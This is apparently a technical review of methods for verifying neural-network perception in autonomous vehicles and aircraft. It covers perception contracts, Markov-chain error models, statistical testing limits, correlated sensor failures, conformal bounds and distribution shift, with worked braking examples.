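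Their method handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs, but the bounds are loose. For camera turns of up to 0.06 degrees in an airport scene, the computed range for a pixel averaged 0.40, on a scale where 1.73 means the pixel could be anything from black to white. Randomly sampled views covered a range of only 0.02. The calculation took 20 minutes for a 160 by 160 pixel image. For a toy bulldozer at 80 by 80 pixels, camera movements of up to 10 cm took 45 minutes. At that rate, a 60 m approach would take more than nine days, not including the time to verify the perception network.

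Li and colleagues prove only that every rendered view lies within the computed pixel ranges, and they leave closed-loop verification to future work. A closed-loop proof built on these ranges would also assume that the reconstruction matches the real place. Long, thin blobs make the ranges especially loose, so the researchers retrained one scene to avoid such blobs. Retraining makes verification easier, but someone would need to check that the altered scene still looks like the original.

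### Counting the network's mistakes

Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a confusion matrix instead of modeling images. This table records how often the network gives each answer for each true state. Its size depends on the number of possible answers, not on the network or the image, so they could use TaxiNet at its full image size.

They divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, and ran the network on 11,108 images. When the aircraft was heading straight, the network reported a straight heading in 67.5% of images, left in 30.4% and right in 2.1%. They used these shares as the probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

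Two steps of the chain show how to calculate risk from mistaken estimates. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and heading straight. The controller should not turn it, but combining the published shares for position and heading gives a 27% chance of a right turn and a 12% chance of a left turn. After a right turn, there is a 3.7% chance that the next estimate causes another right turn, which takes the heading past the 35-degree limit. The chance of both right turns is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. A standard program took less than a tenth of a second to calculate the risk of leaving the taxiway over 30 steps.

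The result is a probability of failure for the simplified aircraft, so it doesn't prove that failure is impossible. It assumes that the test images are independent samples of what the aircraft will encounter and that those conditions don't change. The chain also treats mistakes at successive steps as independent. If whatever caused the first wrong turn always caused a second, the 1% would become 27%.

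The counts are also uncertain. The network never mistook the far right of the taxiway for the left in 629 images, so the chain assigns that mistake zero probability. But a mistake that occurs in 0.5% of images would be absent from about one in 23 samples of that size. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for sampling error, but the intervals left out transitions that never occurred in the data, and the calculation could not go beyond four steps in two hours.

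In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu responds to doubts about the images by calling this an average-case analysis and arguing that a system should at least be safe in the average case. That is a reasonable minimum, and a system that fails it needs no further study. The talk also covers runtime checks for TaxiNet and a method for deriving the conditions its estimates must meet for the aircraft to stay safe.

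### How far may the stand-in differ from the real camera?

Strictly, the generator-based proofs hold only if the generator matches the real camera exactly, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world.

The vehicle may still be safe, because a different image does no harm if the controller's response stays within the range the analysis covered. Engineers could first calculate a tolerance, which is how much extra error in the estimate the loop can absorb before its reachable set touches an unsafe state. A network verifier would then prove local robustness around generated images instead of photographs, showing how far an image can be from a generated one without causing that much error. Finally, the engineers would have to show that real images are at least that close to generated ones. Neither taxiing study calculated such a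 tolerance, though Katz and Corso's team list combining the generator with pixel noise as future work.

They measured the mismatch by using a verifier to find, for each training image, the closest image that the generator could produce for the same state. A distance of 1 is equivalent to changing one pixel from black to white, or changing each of 128 pixels by about 23 brightness levels, which is more than ten times the two levels in a typical robustness certificate. In the worst match, the line at the runway's edge was at a slightly different angle than in the training image. Such a shift may change few pixels, but the angle is also evidence of the aircraft's heading, so a small distance in pixels doesn't guarantee a small error in the estimate. The training images came from a simulator, so the measurement also leaves out any difference between the simulator and a real camera.

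The car that brakes at an estimated 55 m can tolerate distance estimates up to 10% too high. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a van 2 m wide covers 40 pixels at 50 m and about 36 at 55 m. An error of 4 pixels in the van's width therefore uses up the margin. In a 32 by 32 image with a 90-degree field of view, the same margin is 0.06 pixels. If the real lens had a focal length more than 9% shorter than the one in the model, a network that judges distance by the van's width would make the car brake too late.

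## What must a contract between perception and control say?

A contract between perception and control must state which estimates perception may give in each true state of the vehicle. The set of permitted estimates must be narrow enough that control can keep the vehicle safe given any of them, but wide enough that a real network can stay within it. The car approaching the broken-down van needs surprisingly little from perception to stay safe.

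### Two proofs instead of one

CoVeNN used assume-guarantee reasoning to verify consecutive parts of one network separately. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead separates perception (the camera and the network) from control (the controller and the vehicle's dynamics). If the controller keeps the vehicle safe whenever perception's estimates satisfy some assumption, and they always do, then the whole system is safe. Engineers have equations for the controller and the dynamics, so they can prove the first condition with established tools, however large the network is.

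In a perception contract, the assumption is that the estimate lies in $M(s)$, the set permitted in the true state $s$. Let $I$ be a set of safe states and $E$ the set of operating conditions. In the notation used here, the two conditions from *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* are:

$$\text{Conformance: for every } s\in I,\ e\in E:\quad N(p(s,e))\in M(s).$$

$$\text{Correctness: for every } s\in I,\ y\in M(s):\quad f(s,h(y))\in I.$$

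The proof alternates between conformance and correctness. The vehicle starts in $I$, so conformance guarantees that the estimate is in $M(s)$. Correctness then guarantees that the next state is in $I$, where conformance applies again. The set $I$ is therefore invariant, meaning the vehicle never leaves it. A network that makes large errors 4 m from a taxiway's centreline can still satisfy its contract if $I$ ends at 3 m.

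A wide $M(s)$ makes it easy for the network to conform but hard for the controller to be correct. If $M(s)$ contained every possible estimate, any network would conform, but few controllers would be correct. Restricting it to the exact truth would make correctness easy to achieve, but no real network would conform.

The network never receives the true state, so a network verifier can't check conformance by itself. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, liken the true state to a "ghost variable", which appears in a program's specification but not in the running program. They conclude that engineers can only test for conformance. They also point out that the vehicle model must allow for everything the real vehicle can do, such as skidding. If a wet road cuts a car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the car needs 60 m to stop, and a proof that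 assumed 50 m no longer applies, however good the state estimates are.

### A contract for the broken-down van

The car travels at 20 m/s and needs 50 m to stop, so it must start braking with at least 50 m left. Suppose perception never overestimates the distance by more than 10%, so $M(d)$ contains every estimate up to $1.1d$. The controller brakes at the first frame with an estimate of $T$ or less and keeps braking until the car stops.

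The car moves 2 m between frames. In the worst case, the estimate in one frame is just above $T$, so the car drives on for another 2 m. The true distance in that frame was at least $T/1.1$. The car therefore stops in time if

$$\frac{T}{1.1}-2\ \ge\ 50,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad T\ \ge\ 1.1\times52=57.2\text{ m}.$$

The 55 m threshold in the earlier examples included no margin for the gap between frames. With that threshold, the car might not start to brake until it was 48 m from the van, and it would then hit the van at about 4.5 m/s.

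This contract is stricter than safety requires. While the van is at least 52 m away, the car can safely drive on for another frame, whatever the estimate. Only the estimate in the frame between 52 m and 50 m matters, and it must not exceed 57.2 m. If it is within that limit, the car will stop even if the network reported an empty road in every earlier frame.

Missed detections and delay both use up distance. If the detector may miss the van in up to $m$ frames in a row, and processing takes an extra $\tau$ seconds, the threshold becomes

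$$T=1.1\times\big(50+2(m+1)+20\tau\big).$$

With three missed frames and a 0.1-second delay, it rises to 66 m. The contract now limits a sequence of frames, so the state $s$ must include a count of recent misses.

A looser contract makes the car brake earlier or drive more slowly. The table's last column applies if the car can't brake for anything estimated to be more than 57.2 m away, perhaps because too many detections beyond that are false.

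| What perception guarantees | Braking threshold at 20 m/s | Top speed with a 57.2 m threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distances in every frame | 52.0 m | 21.1 m/s |
| At most 10% too high, in every frame | 57.2 m | 20.0 m/s |
| At most 20% too high, in every frame | 62.4 m | 19.0 m/s |
| At most 10% too high, up to three misses in a row, 0.1 s extra delay | 66.0 m | 18.3 m/s |

A contract that only limits overestimates doesn't rule out false alarms. A network that always reported a van 10 m ahead would satisfy it as long as any real van was farther away, and the car would never move. Engineers need a further requirement, for example that no estimate falls below the threshold when the next 100 m of road are clear. If sudden braking could cause a collision from behind, the state must also include the following car. Waiting for a second detection would filter out false alarms that last one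 frame, but it would raise the threshold by 2.2 m. Uber's one-second delay, which had the same purpose, would add 22 m at this speed.

### Why the bound should vary with the state

The simplest contract uses one error bound in metres for every state. Suppose the network's distance estimates are up to 10% too high and the contract covers the last 150 m of the approach. A single bound must allow for the largest error in that range, 15 m, so the threshold has to be 52 + 15 = 67 m. With the bound that varies with distance, the threshold only has to be 57.2 m. Mitra and colleagues report that uniform bounds work where the environment hardly changes, but become too restrictive as it varies more.

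The error a vehicle can tolerate also depends on its state. Astorga and colleagues note that a car in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge. This holds only if the safety requirement is to stay in the lane. Under a stricter requirement, the middle can be where the car tolerates the least error.

### Fitting a contract to the controller and the data

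Hsieh and colleagues faced this problem in 2022 with a simulated electric car that kept to its lane at 2.8 m/s. Its perception network, LaneNet, takes 512 by 256 pixel colour images and estimates the car's heading and its distance from the lane's centre. They divided the possible positions and headings into as many as 160 cells. In each cell, they fitted a linear formula to the network's estimates to allow for any consistent bias, and used the formula's prediction as the centre of $M(s)$. An optimisation program then searched for the estimate nearest that centre that would make the controller increase the car's tracking error, a combined measure of distance and heading. They set the radius of $M(s)$ just below the distance to that estimate. Computing each contract took between 5 and 23 minutes.

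These contracts are correct by construction, but the network may not always conform to them. To measure how often it does, Hsieh and colleagues tested at least 300 images per cell. With the finest grid, more than 90% of estimates conformed in several cells, but almost none did around the centre of the lane, because a perfectly centred car has no tracking error and any mistake increases it. When they required only that the error stay below a fixed limit, the problem at the centre disappeared. The remaining low scores were mostly in cells where the car was far from the centre and pointing outwards, which is actually dangerous. A robot driving between rows of crops showed the same pattern under the original, stricter requirement.

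Astorga and colleagues replaced the discs with decision trees, which can describe more complicated shapes. Their program starts with pairs, each containing a true state and the network's estimate of it, and proposes a tree that permits all of them. A solver then looks for any other pair that the tree permits but that would take the vehicle out of the invariant set. If it finds one, the program adds that pair as a forbidden example, proposes a new tree and runs the solver again.

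The resulting contracts can be hard to interpret. One first checks the sum of the position error in metres and the heading error in radians. If the sum is below 0.163, the heading estimate may be at most 0.132 radians (7.6 degrees) too high, and otherwise two different limits apply. Astorga and colleagues doubt that a person could write such a contract by hand. Rounding and approximated trigonometry also sometimes caused the solver to return only false counterexamples, and the program then accepted the contract without a complete proof that it was correct.

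### Shrinking the operating conditions until the proof works

Sometimes a network cannot satisfy a tight enough contract in every kind of weather and light. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore narrows the conditions the contract covers. Its main example is a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. The aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point and must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway. A network finds key points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and direction.

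The method samples about 40,000 combinations of state and lighting and fits a contract that contains at least 91% of the resulting estimates. It then computes every state the aircraft could reach given any estimate the contract permits. If some of these states lie outside the boxes, the method divides the starting states into smaller sets, removes lighting conditions in which the estimates are poor, and fits a new contract. It stops when the proof succeeds or when it finds starting states and conditions that lead to failure.

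For one set of starting states, the proof succeeded after 12 rounds, with a contract that contained 92.4% of the estimates. The method had removed many of the dimmest and brightest lighting conditions, and some nearly normal ones in which sun glare hid the key points. All 30 random simulated landings under the remaining conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 under the removed conditions were unsafe.

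Those 30 safe landings included 410 estimates outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. The proof requires every estimate to meet the contract, so it doesn't strictly cover these landings. The aircraft can evidently land safely despite occasional violations, but the contract doesn't specify how many are acceptable or how long they can last.

For a second system, a drone that flies through a series of gates, the contract contained only 72.4% of the sampled estimates. The drone still completed all 20 simulated flights safely under the remaining conditions, but failed 19 of 20 outside them.

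In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) use a similar loop to prove that a landing aircraft's deviation from its planned path shrinks to less than 3.6 m. They check this by applying CROWN, a network-verification method, to the flight equations and the contract instead of the perception network. They find suitable contracts for simulated images and for Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow.

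Engineers can also use a separate error model for each condition. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) does this for bright and dark images of a taxiway and combines the results to analyse runs in which the light changes.

### The least that perception must do

Păsăreanu and colleagues derive the requirement without analyzing the network. They model the aircraft on the taxiway and its controller as a finite set of states, and let perception report any estimate. Their program first checks that the aircraft is safe with perfect perception. It then works backwards from the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far, and forbids every estimate that could lead to them. The result is the weakest assumption, which permits exactly the sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe.

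The coarsest model has three bands of position and three of heading, so perception has nine possible answers. Suppose the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and pointing right. The weakest assumption permits the correct answer, "right, pointing right", and two wrong ones, "centre, pointing right" and "right, pointing straight". All three make the controller turn left, which is the only safe command. The other six answers lead to commands that would take the aircraft off the taxiway or past the 35-degree limit.

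This greatly changes how good the network appears. According to the error rates Păsăreanu and colleagues list, the network outputs the correct position band in 60.2% of such cases and the correct heading in 51.6%. If the two errors are independent, the answer is exactly right only 31% of the time, but acceptable 74% of the time. A 26% failure rate is still far too high for an aircraft, but developers could now train the network to avoid the unacceptable errors. The project's industry partner has used these rules to help write requirements for the network.

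The method scaled well in this example. With position divided into 101 bands, the model had 92,709 states, and a laptop computed an assumption with 301 states in 82 seconds. But this aircraft moves in simple discrete steps, and the number of states grows quickly with the number of variables.

### Dividing the system's contract by the controller's

The calculation for the van derived the requirements on perception from those on the whole car and the behavior of its controller. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that automates this operation, called the quotient. A Pacti contract lists assumptions about a component's inputs and guarantees about its outputs, all written as linear inequalities.

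Their driving example is a car that must stop for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, at a distance $d$ between 1 and 10. The system contract requires the car to behave safely with a probability of at least $0.99(1-0.1d)$. Let $r$ be the detector's true-positive rate, the share of pedestrians that it recognizes as pedestrians. Analysis of the controller shows that the probability of safe behaviour is at least $1.58r-0.622$, provided that $r$ is at least 0.6. The detector therefore has to satisfy

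$$1.58r-0.622\ \ge\ 0.99(1-0.1d),\qquad\text{or}\qquad r\ \ge\ 1.02-0.063d.$$

The detector must recognize 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and about 71% at a distance of 5. From about 6.7 outwards, the requirement stays at its minimum of 60%.

A perception team could test a detector against these figures, which is more than most specifications offer. But the system contract in the example guarantees safe behaviour only 49.5% of the time at a distance of 5, and guarantees nothing at 10. Incer and colleagues also derived the controller's figures from a Markov chain that uses the detector's error rates and treats errors in successive frames as independent. It is also unclear whether test results can replace proofs in this kind of calculation. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) identifies extending testing soundly from single properties to contracts as an open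 question.

### Building the error bound into the controller

Engineers can also start from an error bound that perception can meet and design the controller around it. One common tool is a control barrier function, a number that is zero or more as long as the vehicle can still avoid danger. The controller may choose only commands that keep this number from falling below zero. For the car, a suitable function is the true distance minus the distance the car needs to stop. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* mentions a version by Dean and colleagues that is robust to measurement error. The idea is to choose a command that is safe in every state the vehicle might be in, given the estimated state and the error bound.

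If the estimated distance is $y$ and perception may overestimate by up to 10%, the van could be as close as $y/1.1$. At a speed of $v$, a robust controller therefore brakes when

$$\frac{y}{1.1}\ \le\ 0.6v+\frac{v^2}{10}.$$

The right-hand side is the stopping distance, including the half-second delay, plus the distance the car covers between frames. The rule gives 57.2 m at 20 m/s and 17.6 m at 10 m/s, so it is less strict at low speed.

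No controller can compensate for an arbitrarily large perception error. The crop robot that Hsieh and colleagues studied hits the plants if it strays more than 38 cm from the middle of its row. If its position estimate could be wrong by 40 cm in either direction, the robot could be touching the plants on either side when the estimate places it in the centre. No steering command is safe in both cases, so the robot would have to stop or use a better sensor.

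### Interfaces that are harder to write down

Most of these contracts limit the errors in a few numbers, such as a distance and an angle. The interfaces in a driving stack like Autoware's are more complicated. A detector outputs a list of objects whose length changes from frame to frame, whereas even Pacti's example concerns a single object at a crosswalk.

A contract for lists must specify which entry belongs to which object before the estimate can be compared with the truth. One-to-one matching is stricter than necessary, since the car still stops if the detector reports the van as two overlapping boxes. For braking, it is enough that every real object in the car's path has at least one entry that is in the path and no more than 10% too far away. This reduces the list to one number, the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the 57.2 m threshold still works. Steering around the van is harder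 to cover, because the proof also needs the positions of oncoming cars and pedestrians, however many there are. The contract would also need to limit phantom objects, which could block the only safe way past.

Tracks add identity and velocity. A tracker can turn small position errors into large speed errors, so the contract has to limit velocity error separately and state how soon after an object appears that limit applies. It also has to cover the tracker's memory, since the same image can produce different tracks depending on the images before it. Li and colleagues faced a simpler version of this problem with the racing drone, which estimates its position from earlier images as well as the current one. They sampled images along the planned route so that the estimator's history would resemble a real flight, but this ties the contract to that route.

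An occupancy map marks each small square of ground as free, occupied or unknown. The natural safety contract is one-sided and requires that no square containing part of an object be marked free. This is again stricter than braking needs. If the squares are half a metre wide, the back of a van 2 m wide covers four of them, and the car will stop if any of the four is marked occupied in time. The error rate per square is therefore a poor measure of safety. With a 1% error rate, all four squares would be wrong only once in 100 million frames if the errors were independent, but once in 100 if they always occurred together. A map with every square marked unknown would satisfy the one-sided contract, so this interface also needs a requirement that lets the car make progress.

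A fully end-to-end model may produce no estimate to constrain. Engineers can then apply the contract to the model's output, stating which commands are permitted in each true state. At 20 m/s, for example, the model must command full braking by the last frame before the van is 50 m away. The taxiway rules are already similar, since they permit an estimate only if the resulting command is safe.

Engineers can test a contract on commands wherever they know the true state, without access to the model's internal vectors. But because the network also does the controller's job, there is no separate controller to prove correct. Any retraining could change the commands, so engineers would have to gather the evidence for conformance again. Some end-to-end models also output a list of objects. A contract on that list helps only if something that controls the car, such as Waymo's separate trajectory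 check, uses the list.

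## How can a perception network be shown to keep its contract?

Engineers can check a perception contract only by comparing the network's estimates with the true values in each test encounter. This gives a statistical upper bound on how often the network breaks the contract. About 3,000 encounters without a failure support a bound of one failure in 1,000 encounters, but a bound of one in 10 million requires about 30 million failure-free encounters. These bounds hold only for conditions like those in the tests.

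### Where the true distance comes from

The contract for the broken-down van lets perception overestimate the distance by at most 10%. To check this, testers need the true distance, which the car never has. In a simulator they know it exactly, because the program placed the van. On a real road they have to measure it, for example with precise satellite positioning on both vehicles, and the measurement has some error. If a recorded distance of 50 m may be half a metre too high, the true distance could be 49.5 m, so testers can accept an estimate of at most 1.1 × 49.5 = 54.45 m. The measurement error therefore reduces the 5 m margin by about a tenth.

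Simulated encounters cost much less, and they can include crashes and rare weather. But Bensalem and colleagues point out that a photo-realistic image is not necessarily a real one, and they ask for a rigorous argument that the gap between simulated and real images is closed. They also consider a deterministic guarantee infeasible for learned components because the environment is too uncertain, so they propose a statistical guarantee that gives a limit on the error rate and the confidence that the limit is right.

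### Thirty million clean encounters

Suppose perception breaks its contract in a share $p$ of encounters, independently each time. The chance of $n$ clean encounters in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that a network meets a target of one failure in 10 million encounters therefore takes about 30 million encounters without a failure. A car that met one stopped vehicle an hour would need about 3,400 years of continuous driving to reach that number. A single failure during the test raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, and the testers need about 47 million encounters in total.

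The target is not too strict, since a fleet that encounters 10 million stopped vehicles a year could meet it and still have one failure a year. If the control half of the proof is correct, the car can hit the van only when perception breaks its contract, so a limit on violations also limits crashes.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to whole vehicles. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

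*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for low crash counts. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the formula above. The figure of 8.8 billion miles does use a Gaussian approximation, but the approximation is close with 96 expected deaths.

A larger fleet of 2,500 such cars would cover 275 million miles in just six months. But the evidence applies only to the version of the software that drove those miles, and developers may retrain a network several times in that period.

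### Why frames are not trials

At 10 frames a second, one car records 30 million frames in 35 days of continuous driving. If every frame counted as an independent trial, a developer could use those frames to claim a failure rate below one in 10 million.

The frames from one approach, however, show the same van in the same light through the same lens. If the van's colour determines whether the detector recognizes it, the 25 frames of an approach count as one trial, and 30 million frames count as 1.2 million trials. The developer can then claim only that perception fails on fewer than one approach in 400,000.

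Often the dependence is weaker. In the earlier example where misses came in runs of one second on average, the correlation between one frame and the next is 0.75. For estimating the miss rate, $n$ such frames are worth about

$$n\times\frac{1-0.75}{1+0.75}=\frac{n}{7}$$

independent ones. Whole approaches can depend on each other too. Driving past the same parked van ten times in one afternoon gives ten approaches but little more information than one. Testers who want to use the $3/n$ rule have to vary the vehicles, places and days, in the proportions in which the car will meet them.

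### How far testing can go

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before self-driving cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose chance of failure on a 10-hour flight must be one in a billion. Its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so a test of one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before the first failure, and a test of 10,000 copies would run for 114 years.

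They also asked whether engineers could extrapolate from the progress of debugging. In one experiment, removing five bugs from a program cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

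Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for $t$ hours without failure should give it only a one-half probability of running for another $t$ hours without failure. Prior evidence can raise that probability, but only if it is very strong. An observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe before the test begins that the system will run for a million hours without failure.

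A good record with earlier products rarely justifies such a belief. If a method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. A training process that has produced eight conforming networks out of eight therefore justifies 90% confidence in the ninth. Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers need a new period of failure-free running after each repair, because a bad fix can do unlimited harm. Retraining changes far more of a network than a typical bug fix changes of a program.

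Testing is still useful for modest targets. A few hundred thousand independent encounters can support a claimed failure rate of one in 100,000. But a car needs a lower rate than that for the things it meets every day, and the standard way to achieve it is to combine several sensors.

### Do a camera and a lidar fail independently?

Suppose the car misses the van only if the camera and the lidar both miss it, and the target for joint misses is one in 10 million. If the misses are independent, their rates multiply, so each sensor may miss one van in about 3,160. About 9,500 encounters without a miss by either sensor would show that both meet this rate. At one stopped vehicle an hour, that test takes 13 months, while testing the joint rate directly would take 3,400 years.

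The saving disappears if the misses are even slightly correlated. With a correlation of 0.01, the joint miss rate is 33 times the target. The test would almost certainly not reveal this, since 9,500 encounters have only about a 3% chance of including even one joint miss.

Butler and Finelli made this argument about redundant software. Suppose each of three versions of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about 3 times in 10 billion hours. If the real rate were once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and would probably never see it happen. Tests can expose a large correlation, but showing that a correlation is small enough takes as long as testing whether the whole system meets its target failure rate.

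The experiments that could measure the correlation in software found that it was substantial. In the best known, which Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails on an input, the others may be more likely to fail on it too. They interpret such experiments as showing that using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the failures were independent.

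Fog could likewise make two sensors miss the same van. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in dense fog, where each sensor misses 10% of vans, and in other weather each misses 0.01%. Assume the misses are independent within each kind of weather. Each sensor then misses about 0.11% of vans overall. Multiplying the two sensors' overall rates suggests that both would miss the van in about 1.2 of every million encounters, but the true figure is about 100 per million, nearly all in fog.

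Testers who measure the miss rates in fog separately will get the right answer. This method works for every shared cause that somebody has thought of, but nobody may have thought of a calibration error or a software fault that delays both sensors. Bensalem and colleagues draw a similar distinction for proofs. An average error rate for perception is enough if perception failures are unrelated to failures in other components. If they may be related, the proof needs a guarantee about the particular input.

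This evidence comes from programs, and that of Gottschalk and colleagues comes from image classifiers, so both may overstate the correlation between camera and lidar failures. Butler and Finelli accept independence for physical breakdowns in hardware with separate housings and power supplies. A cracked camera lens, for example, is little evidence that the lidar's motor will fail. But a van can be hard for both sensors to detect when neither has broken down, and a second sensor should be credited for those cases only as far as joint tests support it.

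### A bound from past errors

Conformal prediction can bound a network's errors, as well as its response to random pixel noise, if testers know the true values. It assumes no particular distribution of errors. Suppose testers record the largest overestimate in each of 999 encounters and sort the results. The 990th smallest, say 8%, becomes the bound. If the next encounter comes from the same source as the first 999, its largest overestimate is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it exceeds the bound is at most 1%.

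The bound can serve as the permitted error in a perception contract, but the method does not reduce the amount of data needed. For a failure rate of one in 10 million, even the largest recorded error is a valid bound only if at least 9,999,999 errors were recorded. The 1% failure rate is also an average over everything the car might meet, so the bound can still fail nearly always in a particular condition.

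Suppose the 8% bound fails in 0.4% of clear-weather encounters and 30% of foggy ones. If 2% of the test encounters were foggy, the overall failure rate is 1%, as promised. If the carmaker then sells the car in a region where 20% of encounters are foggy, the overall rate rises to 6.3%, even though the rate in each kind of weather is unchanged. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data behind a guarantee and the data the system receives in use. Engineers who know the new share of fog can correct for it by weighting the test results, but weighting cannot correct for snow if the tests included none.

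*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* uses the absence of distribution shift as its example of an assumption that links a proof to the world. Its general scheme is that a guarantee proved about a model becomes a guarantee about the real system only if the assumptions hold there. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, published between 2014 and 2024. An assumption could fall into several categories, and the shares were:

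| Category | Share of assumptions |
|---|---|
| Modelling, such as how the mathematics simplifies the system and whether the model is accurate | 53.8% |
| External constraints, such as other road users, faults and the simulators used | 19.0% |
| Physical, such as starting states, timing and the limits of brakes and steering | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common guarantee, at 27%, but safety claims came with assumptions about perception less often than claims about performance or feasibility did. Assumptions specific to neural networks were even rarer. The 8.5% figure alone does not show that researchers neglect perception, because the survey covers many systems without a camera and some papers include perception in a general model of the system. One paper in the survey explicitly assumes that at most $k$ measurements are missing in any window of length $m$.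 Its safety proof holds only under this condition, which an engineer can check against recorded data.

### Checking the model where the system will work

If a guarantee rests on a model, engineers can measure how well the model fits the environment where the system will be used and report the result with the guarantee. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* by separating verification, which proves something about a model, from validation, which tests the model against a new environment.

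The model built by Peper and colleagues resembles the Markov chain that Păsăreanu and colleagues built from TaxiNet's mistakes. Peper and colleagues divide the true states into tiles and count how often perception gives each estimate in each tile. They replace each observed share with a confidence interval instead of treating it as exact. A model-checking program then computes the lowest chance that the system stays safe, given any probabilities within the intervals. The algorithm as published gives an interval only to estimates that occurred at least once, so the model still omits any mistake that didn't appear in the data.

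For validation, they collect data in the new environment and ask how probable it is that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. They start by treating all error rates in a tile as equally likely, update that belief with the new counts, draw many possible sets of rates from the result, and record the share that fits. The final guarantee has one probability inside another:

$$\Pr\big[\,\Pr(\text{the run is safe})\ge 1-\beta\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\gamma.$$

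Here $1-\beta$ comes from the proof, and $1-\gamma$ is the confidence that the model fits the new environment. A developer who moves the system to a foggier region keeps the same $\beta$ but has to measure $\gamma$ again.

Peper and colleagues first tried this on a simulated agent that moves towards a target using noisy estimates of the target's position. From ten starting points, the guaranteed chance of success ranged from 69% to 84%. In four tests in the original environment, the confidence that the model fitted the environment was 65% to 78%, and the agent succeeded in every run. In ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates, the confidence was zero, and the agent succeeded in 2.5% to 50.5% of runs.

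The separation is clear partly because the altered environments were so different. The smallest added error was 2.45 units, and the agent only had to come within 2 units of the target. Peper and colleagues left out milder shifts, for which a developer would most need the method, because they could not clearly label them as inside or outside the model.

The confidence figure is also weaker than the formula suggests. It is the median over all tiles, so the model may fit badly in almost half of them. Peper and colleagues chose the median because the minimum was too sensitive to tiles with little data. But the proof requires the intervals to hold in all 576 tiles. If each tile had a 78% chance of fitting, independently of the others, the chance that all of them fitted would be practically zero. The system might still be safe, as the perfect success rate suggests, but the formula would no longer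 justify that conclusion.

The second experiment uses a real vision network to estimate the position of a toy car on a hill from noisy images. For the two starting states that Peper and colleagues report, the guarantee that the car reaches the top within 200 steps was 99.9%. In both states, the car is already near the top and moving fast, so it needs only a few steps. They name scalability as the method's main limitation.

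### Running the contract backwards

A contract gives the permitted estimates for each true state. On the road, the car has only the estimate, so it needs to use the contract in reverse to find the true states for which that estimate is permitted. The robust braking rule for the van does this when it divides the estimated distance by 1.1 to get the shortest true distance that fits the estimate.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra extend this idea to a simulated cruise-control system that follows another car and keeps to its lane. They train a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random variables, on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states. Running it repeatedly on one estimate gives a set of possible true states. The system picks the riskiest of them, the one closest to a collision or to leaving the lane, and passes it to the controller. The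 method keeps using the original controller, unlike a monitor that triggers a fallback.

They tested 54 scenarios that combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With a YOLO detector, a depth camera and LaneNet, only the nine clear-weather scenarios were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe and did no harm in clear weather. The 33 corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception. They could not be compared with runs of the uncorrected system, which had not completed those scenarios safely.

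Miao and his co-authors attribute the remaining 12 failures to the learned contract. In their logs, the true state sometimes lay outside the inferred set, which the safety theorem requires never to happen. On data held back from training, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If the errors were independent, only one in ten runs of 25 estimates would be free of violations, so most of the 33 successful runs probably had at least one.

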